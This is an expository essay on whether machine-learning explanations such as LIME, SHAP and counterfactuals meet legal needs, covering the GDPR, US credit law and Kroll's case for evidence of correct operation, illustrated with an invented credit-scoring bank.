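# Whether explanations of machine learning decisions give the understanding that law and policy require

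## What an explanation is and what legal processes need from it

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine learning systems to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. In machine learning, a program derives its rule from records of past cases instead of following one written by hand. The rule can predict well but be so complex that its developers cannot explain in ordinary words why it turned a particular person down. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the branch of computer science that tries to provide such explanations. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to a 2016 call for research by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department.

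In the United States, a creditor who turns down an applicant must send a notice with the "principal reasons" (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Scholars disagree about whether the explanations that computer scientists produce give courts, regulators and refused applicants what they need. Some defend a legal right to an explanation. Others would rather have evidence that the system works correctly, or want the organisation to defend the rule it applies, and some think an individual right inside data protection law is the wrong remedy. They disagree partly because people use the word "explanation" for several quite different things.

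### How a learned model reaches a decision

In credit scoring, a lender collects records of past borrowers' income, debts and credit history, and of whether each borrower repaid. A learning algorithm adjusts a formula until its outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The lender then enters a new applicant's income, debts and credit history into the formula and compares the resulting number with a threshold. Tajouri and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, the model's output is only a recommendation. People choose the threshold and decide whether to follow the result.

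An invented bank will serve as the example. It scores applicants like this, with income in thousands of euros a year:

Score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 8 × missed payments

The bank grants credit for scores of 50 or above. An applicant who earns 36,000 euros and has two missed payments on record scores 40 + 18 − 16 = 42, a sum anyone can check by hand, so the bank refuses.

Models used in practice are seldom this small. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), gradient-boosted trees now dominate the benchmarks for credit scoring. Such a model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. A neural network's internal state can include millions of interlinked variables. In either kind of model, the effect of a missed payment on the score may depend on income, the age of the account and dozens of other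 things at once, so an applicant would learn nothing from a printout of the formula.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes more than 130 inputs, and its maker does not publish the formula. Disclosing a model's formula would end the secrecy but would not make the model any less complicated.

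### Readable models, and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow its calculation, as with the bank's formula. Rudin wants such models for all high-stakes decisions because their explanations cannot differ from what they compute. She reports that a model with three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS does. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with naturally meaningful features. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* contradicts her on credit, reporting that boosted trees beat simple baselines by a margin that lenders are unwilling to give up. Some of the gap may come from how researchers run the comparison. Rudin builds her simple models by repeatedly examining the results, cleaning the data and fitting again, whereas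 a benchmark normally holds the data fixed.

Readability also depends on the model's size and the reader's expertise. A weighted sum is easy to follow with two inputs but too hard to follow with a thousand. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, classes logistic regression, the traditional method of credit scoring, as interpretable, but adds that interpreting it takes some expertise.

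A lender that keeps its complex model has to add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterward. Feature attribution, the most common kind, gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the two standard attribution methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The idea is that a curved surface looks flat from close up. LIME takes the one case in question and makes many altered copies of it. It runs the black box on every copy, gives the copies most like the original the most weight, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

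L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where *f* is the black box, πₓ measures closeness to the case *x*, L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* in that neighbourhood, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The weights in *g* are the explanation. They hold near *x* only, and a feature that decides one application may hardly matter in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if *f* bends sharply even close to *x*, there may be no faithful straight-line account of it. Applied to the bank's formula, LIME would simply return 0.5 and −8, since that formula is a straight line everywhere.

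"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, shows what attribution is good for. A program that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The attribution exposed a worthless rule that the accuracy figure had hidden, though the researchers who read it knew what a sensible rule would look like.

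The other standard method is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part. The features play the part of the workers. What they divide is the gap between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this person. The share of feature *i* is

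φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here F is the set of all features, S is any group of them without *i*, and f(S) is the expected score for a person when we know only the features in S. The right-hand bracket is the change in the expected score when we also learn *i*. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all possible orders of learning the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*. So φᵢ is the average change in the expected score from learning *i*, taken over all possible orders.

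With two features the sum is short. The bank's average applicant earns 44,000 euros, has 0.5 missed payments and scores 40 + 22 − 4 = 58. Learning that the refused applicant earns 36,000 euros lowers the expected score from 58 to 54, and then learning of the two missed payments lowers it to 42. In the opposite order, the score falls from 58 to 46 and then to 42. In both orders income contributes −4 and missed payments −12, which added to the average give the applicant's score, 58 − 4 − 12 = 42. Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for a weighted sum of independent inputs, in which each input's contribution is its weight times its difference from the average. With income in thousands of euros, that is 0.5 × (36 − 44) = −4 for income and −8 × (2 − 0.5) = −12 for missed payments.

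The order makes no difference here because the formula only adds. Suppose instead that low income and missed payments together lowered the score by a further 4 points, to 38, with the other three figures unchanged. Income would then lower the score by 4 or 8 points depending on the order, and missed payments by 12 or 16. SHAP reports the averages, −6 and −14. Averaging is a convention for splitting a joint effect, but a principled one. Lundberg and Lee prove that only this additive attribution satisfies three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature whose effect grows never gets less. The attributions also depend on the baseline. Missed payments lower this applicant's score by 12 points relative to the average applicant and by 16 relative to someone who never missed one.

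Counterfactual explanations state which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision, without assigning each input a share in it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have been offered it at £45,000. Everything else stays constant, and ideally the change is the smallest that would alter the decision, which the paper calls the "closest possible world". One fewer missed payment would have brought the refused applicant to exactly 50 and to approval. So would an income of 52,000 euros. Which of these is "closest" depends on how one weighs a missed payment against 16,000 euros, and mathematics does not settle that. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment, although the first counterfactual is very useful if their record is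 wrong. The paper therefore suggests offering several counterfactuals, chosen partly for what the person can change. Computing them requires only querying the model, not looking inside it, which suits companies with trade secrets.

The newest kind of explanation is written by a language model, the type of system behind chatbots. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) distinguishes two tasks a language model might do, which are translating attribution figures into prose and working out the important factors without such figures. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes an example of the first, a letter that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from SHAP values for a case in a public German data set. The letter gives the likelihood of credit risk as 70%, against a threshold of 25%. It names the length of the loan as the main factor, followed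 by the balance of the current account, and adds that the credit history counted in the applicant's favour. The loan was for 48 months, while approved applicants average about 18. The letter quoted the applicant's data without error and gave the factors the same direction and order of importance as the SHAP values, but this does not show whether the SHAP values match the model.

Sometimes a language model makes the decision itself, and its user then asks it for the reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls the answer a self-explanation. It finds that self-explanations are often plausible, but that their faithfulness, the degree to which they report what the model did, remains an open question. Researchers have doubts about the faithfulness of every kind of post-hoc explanation.

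### What legal processes have to find out

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) surveys when US law requires human decision-makers to explain themselves and finds little consistency. A judge must give reasons for a sentence, for example, but no one can make a jury explain which witness it believed. The content of a required explanation varies much less. People want to know the main factors in a decision, whether changing one factor would have changed the result, and why two similar cases came out differently. Attribution methods can identify the main factors, and counterfactuals can show the effect of a change, so the paper concludes that AI systems can mostly meet the standard that the law sets for humans.

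Factors are only part of what a legal process has to establish, however. At least five questions come up, and different people ask them.

| Question | Who mainly asks it | In the credit example |
|---|---|---|
| Were the facts right? | The affected person, then a court | Did the applicant miss two payments, or one? |
| Was the rule lawful? | A court; the legislature when it sets the limits | May a lender deduct 8 points for each missed payment, whatever the cause? |
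| Does the system work? | A regulator | Do people who score below 50 in fact default more often? |
| How can someone challenge the result? | The affected person | Who can reverse the refusal, and on what evidence? |
| Who is responsible? | A court; the legislature when it allocates liability | The bank, the firm that built the score, or the agency that supplied the payment record? |

An explanation helps the applicant check the facts mostly by showing which ones to look at. The applicant may be the only one who knows that the second missed payment never happened, and seeing "missed payments: −12" is a good reason to check. A plain list of the data the bank used would help nearly as much.

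The lawfulness of a rule is a harder question, because courts care which reasons they get and when. Under the American doctrine for public agencies, which Brandes (2026) describes in *Record Sufficiency*, a court judges an agency on the grounds it invoked when it acted, and treats reasons supplied later as suspect, as "post hoc rationalization". Despite the similar name, what computer scientists call a post-hoc explanation need not be a rationalisation in the court's sense, since a later calculation can truthfully report what the model did. If the explanation is unfaithful, though, it is what the doctrine exists to exclude. Private lenders fall outside that doctrine, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that the text and purposes of US credit law also require the stated reasons to be the real ones.

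Judging whether the system works requires evidence from thousands of cases, and the figures −4 and −12 for one applicant hardly help. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that some errors, and some kinds of discrimination, may show up only in aggregate. A regulator therefore needs outcome statistics. If it wants an explanation at all, it wants a global one, which describes how the model treats everyone, for example by giving the average size of each feature's SHAP value across all applicants. The refused applicant needs a local explanation, which covers a single decision.

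According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), people are likely to settle most disputes over algorithmic decisions by negotiating with the decision-maker rather than in court. Information other than an explanation can help them do this. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives the example of the model's uncertainty. Learning that the model had low confidence about a case does not show why it decided as it did, but it strengthens the argument for overturning the decision.

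Of the things legal processes need to establish, responsibility is the least related to what post-hoc methods compute. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) compares a refused borrower, who asks which attribute was decisive and what to change, with the police, insurers and injured people after a self-driving car crash, who ask who is accountable. A system can explain its output well without showing who is accountable. Legislatures can also assign responsibility without requiring an explanation. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays because its product caused the injury, regardless of its reasons for the design.

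### Explanation, justification and evidence of correct operation

People who debate these questions often use one word for three things, including explanation and justification. An explanation describes how a decision was made. For example, missed payments lowered an applicant's score by 12 points from the average, and income lowered it by 4. A justification gives reasons why the decision, or the rule behind it, is acceptable by legal or other norms. The bank might argue that missed payments predict future ones, that lenders are legally expected to check whether a borrower can repay, and that deducting 8 points for each missed payment is proportionate to the risk.

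Scholars disagree about how explanation and justification relate. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how it was actually made. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which starts from legal scholarship, treats the explanation as part of the justification. A bank could justify a refusal without knowing how its model arrived at it under the computer scientists' usage, but not under the lawyers' usage. The lawyers' usage fits better where a court reviews the grounds on which someone actually acted, because a good argument that played no part in the decision does not count.

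Evidence of correct operation is a separate category. It consists of tests, records, audits or proofs showing that a system suits its purpose and meets its specification, which states what the system must do. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) describes how engineers of safety-critical systems, in aviation for instance, write assurance cases, documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system operates as intended. The bank's evidence would include the formula its credit committee approved, tests showing that the program computes that formula, and repayment figures for past applicants on either side of 50. None of this evidence needs to mention the refused applicant, which limits its use. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that statistics about overall performance cannot be used to assign blame for a particular decision.

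A system can pass on one of these counts and fail on another. Suppose the credit committee approved a deduction of 4 points per missed payment and a programmer typed 8. Under the approved rule, the applicant scores 40 + 18 − 8 = 50 and gets the loan. SHAP would still report −12 for missed payments, which is correct for the program that ran, and only someone who compares the program with the specification will find the mistake. Or suppose the formula deducted points for the applicant's religion. The program might run exactly as specified and predict repayment well, and a faithful attribution would list religion as a factor, but no test result could make the deduction lawful. And if the second missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, the bank has refused someone who qualified for the loan, even though the rule may be defensible, the program correct and the explanation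 faithful.

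## The case for a legal right to an explanation

If a bank refuses an applicant because of somebody else's missed payment, the applicant needs to find out that the bank counted that payment. The bank has no reason to look for the mistake, since its program ran correctly, and a regulator comparing default rates across thousands of customers will not spot one mixed-up record. The applicant has the strongest interest in finding the mistake, so supporters of a right to an explanation want applicants to get the information they need to find it. Supporters also have arguments that apply when nobody has made a mistake.

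### Why affected people need reasons

The best-known argument comes from due process, the principle that people should learn the case against them and have a chance to answer it. People can hardly challenge an outcome they do not understand. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, find this argument in UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which connects explainability with the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. The OECD likewise recommends giving people enough information to challenge an AI system's output, though neither recommendation is binding.

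The argument is strongest where people cannot see the fault from their own case. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) notes that opaque decisions make it hard for people to tell whether they have been discriminated against. In the 1980s a British medical school sorted applications with a program that had learned from the files of earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the human selectors had. A rejection letter alone gave a woman no grounds for complaint, but learning that her sex had lowered her score would have given her the beginnings of a legal claim.

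Due process mainly helps people who received a wrong decision. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends the right on the broader basis of what she calls informed self-advocacy. People spend much of their lives inside hierarchical institutions that they did not choose, and they need to know the rules to represent their own interests there. An applicant who knows how heavily a bank counts missed payments can set up automatic payments, wait before applying or try another lender. Knowing the rules is just as useful to someone the bank was right to refuse. Self-advocacy also requires more than the reasons for one refusal, because applicants cannot plan without knowing how the bank will treat their next application.

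A duty to give reasons may also discipline the people who decide. If the bank must tell every refused applicant which factors counted, it has a motive to remove any factor it would be embarrassed to name. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of newly graduated doctors, who have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues until the risk of error falls. They add that society may want company directors to explain themselves publicly even when nothing looks wrong, because directors can be tempted to enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense. But they also cite research in which having to explain decisions improved some choices and worsened others, and they warn that someone may drop the best solution for a worse one that is easier to defend in law.

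Other arguments concern respect and legitimacy. Edwards and Veale call the right to an explanation probably the wrong remedy and prefer impact assessments, codes of conduct and certification. Margot Kaminski (2018), reviewing their article for the law journal Jotwell, replies that such a system also needs some form of transparency, since the industry may capture it without public oversight. She adds that explaining individual decisions has "legitimizing" and "dignitary" value, meaning that it makes the exercise of power over people more acceptable and treats them as people who are owed reasons. Prajescu and Confalonieri similarly describe the right as moral before it is legal.

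Supporters of the right also expect people to accept a decision more readily when they understand it, even if it goes against them. This is the weakest of their arguments. Acceptance is desirable only if the decision deserves it, and a believable explanation could also lead people to accept a wrongful refusal.

### When the law demands explanations from people

Explanations take time, so no legal system demands them for everything. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society tends to demand an explanation under three conditions:

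- The decision affects someone other than the person who made it. Investors who lose their own money owe nobody an account of their strategy, but those who lose a client's money may.
- Someone can use the answer, for example to compensate an injured person or to decide better next time.
- There is some reason to suspect an error. The inputs may look wrong, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon. The outcome may be baffling, as when two apparently identical applicants get different answers. Or the decision-maker may have an incentive to cheat.

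US civil procedure follows roughly the same pattern. A plaintiff has to show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can redress, and then present some evidence of wrongdoing before the defendant must respond. The amount of evidence required varies a good deal. In most discrimination cases the plaintiff needs some sign of intentional bias, but in employment, housing and criminal jury selection, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a race or gender can be enough to make the other side explain. A public agency has to explain a new policy when it adopts one, but courts usually presume that its later individual decisions are correct. Jurors don't have to explain their verdicts, partly because of a fear that having to do so would lead them to choose popular verdicts over legally correct ones. The law can also drop a requirement to give reasons. Before 1969,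 American couples had to prove wrongdoing by one spouse to get a divorce, but every state now lets them divorce without giving a specific reason.

The refused applicant easily meets the first two conditions, since the refusal affects them and the bank can reverse it. The third condition, grounds for suspicion, is a problem because a person facing an opaque decision often gets those grounds from the explanation itself. A rule that requires suspicion first would therefore exclude the applicant with the mixed-up record. American law avoids this by requiring lenders to send the principal reasons to every credit applicant they refuse.

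Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose, as a starting point, that an AI system should be able to explain its decisions wherever the law would require a human to do so. Otherwise, organisations could escape their existing duties by handing decisions to software. The explanation need not describe the system's internal workings, since the law has never required a description of the neurons in an official's brain. One can identify the legally relevant factors by varying the inputs and watching the output. For example, to learn whether race affected a loan decision, one runs the application again with only the race changed.

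They treat the explanation as the product of a separate system. Given an applicant's data *x*, that system produces a readable rule whose predictions must match the model's for *x* and for small changes to *x*, a property they call counterfactual faithfulness. A person who is told that income was decisive, and whose income then rises, can reasonably expect a different answer. Anyone with access to both systems can count how often their predictions agree, so a regulator could require agreement in some proportion of cases, or only in certain contexts.

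The proposal requires engineering work that human decisions do not. A doctor can usually reconstruct the reasons for a diagnosis years later, but a lender that uses a model has to decide in advance to store the inputs and keep the model. A model that never receives a protected characteristic, such as an applicant's age or gender, may infer it from shopping data, and nobody can test for this unless someone has recorded the characteristic. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want the law to allow developers to collect such data, solely for checking the system. If a court later asks about a characteristic that nobody thought to record, the explanation may not be available.

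### What the GDPR says

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) places most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. Its main provisions on automated decisions are these:

| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | When the controller collects the data from the person, or obtains them elsewhere | Notice that automated decision-making exists, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and envisaged consequences |
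| Article 15 | Whenever the person asks | The same information, in the same words, and access to their own data |
| Article 22 | When a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | A right not to be subject to such a decision, with exceptions |
| Recital 71 | Helps to interpret Article 22 | Safeguards that "should" include an explanation of the decision |

A solely automated decision is one made without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The article does not mention an explanation, but Recital 71 gives a similar list of safeguards and adds the right "to obtain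 an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, and they guide its interpretation but are not binding by themselves.

### The dispute over whether the GDPR creates a right

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, predicted that the law would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. They expected the law to cause large difficulties for industry, but also to give computer scientists a chance to lead in designing algorithms that avoid discrimination and allow explanation.

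In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argue that the law contains no such right. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, makes the case again and argues that the word "explanation" occurs only in the recital. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed putting an explanation of the decision into the binding article as well, but the final text left it out.

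The remaining possible basis for the right is the "meaningful information" that Articles 13 to 15 require. Controllers must give the notices under Articles 13 and 14 before they make any decision, so the notices can describe only how the system works in general. People can use Article 15 after a decision, but it repeats the wording of the other two, and Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that it requires the same general information. They also point out that all three articles refer to the first and fourth paragraphs of Article 22 but not the third, which contains the right to contest a decision. The legislators would probably have mentioned that paragraph if they had meant the information to help people contest decisions.

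Selbst and Powles, in *"Meaningful Information" and the Right to Explanation* (2018), concede that no single provision of the GDPR is labelled a right to explanation, but maintain that Articles 13 to 15 grant one, "whether one uses the phrase or not". They argue for interpreting the right functionally, according to what a person must be able to do with the information. At a minimum, it must enable people to exercise their other rights under the GDPR and human rights law, including the right to contest a decision. An applicant who knows only that a bank generally considers income and payment history has little basis for contesting its decision.

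The disagreement is therefore largely about method. Wachter and Mittelstadt infer what the legislators intended from the wording, the timing and the discarded drafts, while Selbst and Powles reason from the purpose of the rights. The timing argument is good for Articles 13 and 14 but weaker for Article 15, since the same words can require more when a particular decision has been made. Official guidance did not end the disagreement. Kaminski read the latest guidance as supporting those who derive the right from the need to contest decisions. Wachter and Mittelstadt called the European data protection regulators' guidelines "very ambiguous" but thought the guidelines supported the narrower view.

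In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled whether the GDPR requires explanations when it held, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". This right does not cover every decision that involves an algorithm. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right for high-risk systems.

### Counterfactuals without opening the model

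Wachter and Mittelstadt denied that the GDPR required explanations but thought that people should get them. With Russell, they proposed that organisations give counterfactuals to anyone who asks about a decision, favourable or unfavourable, whether or not a human took part in it. Counterfactuals protect trade secrets and disclose no data about other customers.

Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights until the outputs fit. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They hold the weights fixed and adjust one person's data until the output changes:

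arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *x* is the person's real data, x′ the altered data, *f* the model and y′ the score the person wants. The squared term measures how far the altered data still are from producing that score, and *d* measures how far they have moved from the real data. The number λ sets the weight of the first term against the second. A program solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance, the paper suggests

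d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

which adds up the changes in all the features *k*, dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD. To get the MAD, one takes the distance of each person's value from the median value and finds the median of those distances. A change of 1,000 euros then counts for less where incomes vary widely. Adding plain differences instead of their squares also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes for a shorter explanation.

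The refused applicant would reach the required score of 50 with one fewer missed payment, or with an income of 52,000 euros, which is 16,000 more than now. Both changes make the squared term zero, so the choice between them depends on the distance. Applicants average 0.5 missed payments, so most presumably have none. The MAD of missed payments is then zero, and the suggested distance cannot be calculated because it requires dividing by the MAD. The bank has to choose another scale. If it treats one missed payment as equal to 10,000 euros of income, the missed payment is 1 unit away and the higher income is 1.6 units away, so the bank tells the applicant about the missed payment. If it treats one missed payment as equal to 20,000 euros, the higher income is only 0.8 units away, so the bank tells the applicant about income instead.

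In an experiment, Wachter and colleagues found that the choice of distance measure mattered just as much. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their LSAT entrance exam score and their race, then asked what would have to be different for five students to get an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the answers included values for race such as 0.3 and −1.0, although race was coded as 0 or 1. When they allowed only 0 or 1, the answer for one student included an earlier grade average of −1.6. Dividing by the MAD produced sensible answers, such as a particular LSAT score.

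For both Black students, however, the counterfactual also included being white, which is direct evidence that the model used race. The white students' counterfactuals did not include race, although the same model had scored them. A counterfactual can therefore reveal that a model uses a forbidden factor, but the model may still use a factor that a particular counterfactual omits.

The paper also compares counterfactuals with local approximations like those LIME produces. In an invented example with a single input, someone wants a score of −10 or below. A straight line fitted to the model near the person's current input predicts −10 at an input of −2.5, but the model's real score there is 91.5. The counterfactual search finds an input of 2.15, which meets the target. The search can check its answer because it keeps running the real model, while a local approximation may be badly wrong a short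 distance from where it was fitted.

Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change the outcome next time. The income figure is most useful for changing the outcome. The applicant learns that a raise to 40,000 euros would not be enough but a raise to 52,000 would, and so knows when it makes sense to reapply.

The missed payment is more useful for contesting the decision, provided that the record of it is wrong. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but someone who does not know which data mattered might have to check tens of thousands of items. After a complaint, the reasons for the score hardly matter if an employee ignores it and decides afresh, but they matter a great deal if the employee still consults the score, or corrects the data and runs the model again. A counterfactual is little use for arguing that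 8 points per missed payment is too harsh, because it only shows what would change the outcome under the existing rule.

A single counterfactual offers the least understanding, because it shows one way to cross the decision threshold and leaves out the rest of the rule. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals may not be enough when someone needs to know how a system works or the rationale for a decision, and that counterfactuals do not supply the statistics needed to assess a system for racial bias.

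### Many counterfactuals, and some that nobody can act on

A model with dozens of inputs may have many true counterfactuals for one applicant, so the organisation can choose which to disclose. The bank could mention the income and leave out the missed payment, and the applicant would never discover that the record was wrong.

Wachter and colleagues answer that organisations should provide a varied set of explanations, which they can produce by starting the search from different random points. The choice among them should take into account what the person can change, how likely the change is and how sensitive the information is. The paper leaves the exact criteria to later research, so a bank would still have much discretion. A better safeguard, which the paper also suggests, is to let affected people or independent auditors query the model themselves through an online interface. The applicant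 could then ask about the missed payment without waiting for the bank to raise it.

More counterfactuals also reveal more of the model. Anyone who knew that the bank used a weighted sum of income and missed payments could work out its whole lending rule from the two counterfactuals above. Each extra missed payment requires another 16,000 euros of income, so someone with none needs 20,000. This would greatly help the applicant's understanding, but companies fear this kind of disclosure, and the paper accepts reasonable limits on the number of counterfactuals. With a complex model, a few counterfactuals would reveal far less, and the applicant would also learn less.

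Some counterfactuals describe changes that nobody can make, such as undoing a missed payment or changing race. They can still reveal an error in the record or a case of discrimination, but they don't work as advice. For advice, the applicant needs a counterfactual that involves something they can change, and there may not be one within reach.

Even a change that looks possible may not have the predicted effect. The formula treats every input as if it could change alone, but people often raise their income by changing jobs, and a model that also counts years with the same employer might then lower their score. Wachter and colleagues defend the simplification for checking data, where an error in one entry need not affect the others. For advice, they suggest calculating the effect of combined changes, such as a new income and a new career. They admit that counterfactuals are not yet reliable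 for images, where the same kind of search finds changes that people can barely see but that completely alter a classifier's answer. The altered data must be realistic as well as close to the original.

The bank may also replace its model before the applicant earns 52,000 euros. Wachter and colleagues suggest keeping the old model for people it has already scored, or a contract in which the lender promises the loan to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. The applicant could then rely on the contract, rather than on the counterfactual as a prediction alone. On their reading, the GDPR does not directly address explanations as a guide to future behaviour, so a lender would have to offer this promise voluntarily.

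## The case for demanding evidence of correct operation

A lender could send every refused applicant a truthful explanation and still run a bad system. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll therefore argues that policy should require organisations to show that their systems suit their purpose and behave as designed, rather than to give a reason for each output. He also rejects the idea that some systems are too complex to understand.

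### Why an explanation may not give understanding

Kroll first points out that a system that produces explanations will also produce them for its wrong answers. SHAP will divide up the score of an applicant the bank wrongly refused just as it would any other score. If the wrong answer is plausible, its explanation may well be plausible too, since missed payments are an unsurprising reason for a bank to refuse someone. He then cites automation bias, people's tendency to believe an answer more readily when it comes from a machine, which can make a misleading explanation more convincing. It takes experiments to establish how strong this effect is in practice.

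Finally, Kroll argues that an explanation often describes only the model, although the system is supposed to be right about the world. "Missed payments: −12" is a fact about the bank's formula, but it does not show that the applicant missed the payments or that people who miss payments tend to default. Suppose a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes. A faithful explanation could report that an applicant's shabby coat lowered the score, but good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could easily dress better to raise their scores. Kroll wants reviewers to reject such a model before anyone uses it.

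The clothing example also partly supports the use of explanations, because the reviewers might have learned about the coat from one. LIME's explanations revealed the newsgroup classifier's flaw in this way. Kroll accepts that explaining single outputs and examining a system's design can support each other. He concludes that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

To show that explanations are unnecessary, he points to online advertising. Companies can hardly tell why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, yet they spend heavily on these systems because they can measure clicks and profits. This is good evidence that a company doesn't need explanations for its own purposes. But the people who see the advertisements have other interests, such as fair treatment, which click rates don't measure.

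### Two applicants with the same record

The earlier example of the invented bank can be used to test whether an explanation shows that a decision is correct. Two people apply for a loan, and each has a record listing an income of 36,000 euros and two missed payments. Both score 42, so the bank refuses them. The first applicant did miss two payments, but the second missed only one. The other missed payment on the second applicant's record belongs to a customer with the same name. With a correct record, the second applicant would have scored 50 and received the loan.

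Both get the same explanation: income −4, missed payments −12. They also get the same counterfactuals. A better explanation method would not help. Any such method computes

E(f, x)

where *f* is the model and *x* is the recorded data. (A baseline such as the average applicant is the same for both.) The two applicants share *f* and *x*, so they must share E. Whether the refusal was correct depends on what they actually did, and that differs between them. Replacing the model with an interpretable one changes nothing, since the bank's formula is already as readable as a model can be.

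So Kroll is right that a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong decision without any sign that the decision is wrong. Supporters of a right to an explanation can still reply that the second applicant, on reading "two missed payments", will remember missing one and complain, while the first will find nothing to correct. The explanation gave the second applicant, the only person who could recognize the error, a reason to check.

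The reply works only when the affected person can check the entry. It would fail if the bank had bought a "reliability score" from another firm, because people can't check such a score from memory. Kroll can accept all this. He counts the notices that US lenders must send, and the GDPR's rights to see and correct data, among the ways of reviewing a system's inputs and outputs. But he denies that the letter itself is evidence that the bank decided correctly.

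The example is an equally strong objection to the evidence he prefers. A test of whether the program computes the approved formula would give the same result for both applicants, because it too uses only the program and the recorded data. Repayment statistics would not reveal the mistake either, because the bank never lent the second applicant any money. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes the same gap in hiring, where employers mostly observe the performance of the people they hired.

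To catch the false entry, the specification would have to cover the records as well as the formula. It might require the bank to match payments to customers by date of birth as well as name, and to check a sample of entries against the original documents. These checks should make such errors rarer, but a wrong entry outside the sample would remain until the applicant complained.

### Understanding a system by its design and by its outcomes

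Kroll calls the idea of a purely opaque system a "category error". Whoever chose to use the system had reasons for thinking it adequate, and outsiders can demand those reasons even if nobody can follow the calculation. In his view, a bank's system is opaque to applicants because the bank has information they lack and can withhold it.

He borrows a distinction from logic. An intensional definition gives a rule for what belongs to a collection, such as "even numbers between 1 and 9", while an extensional definition lists the members (2, 4, 6, 8). In the same way, people can understand a system through its goals and design, or through its inputs, outputs and outcomes.

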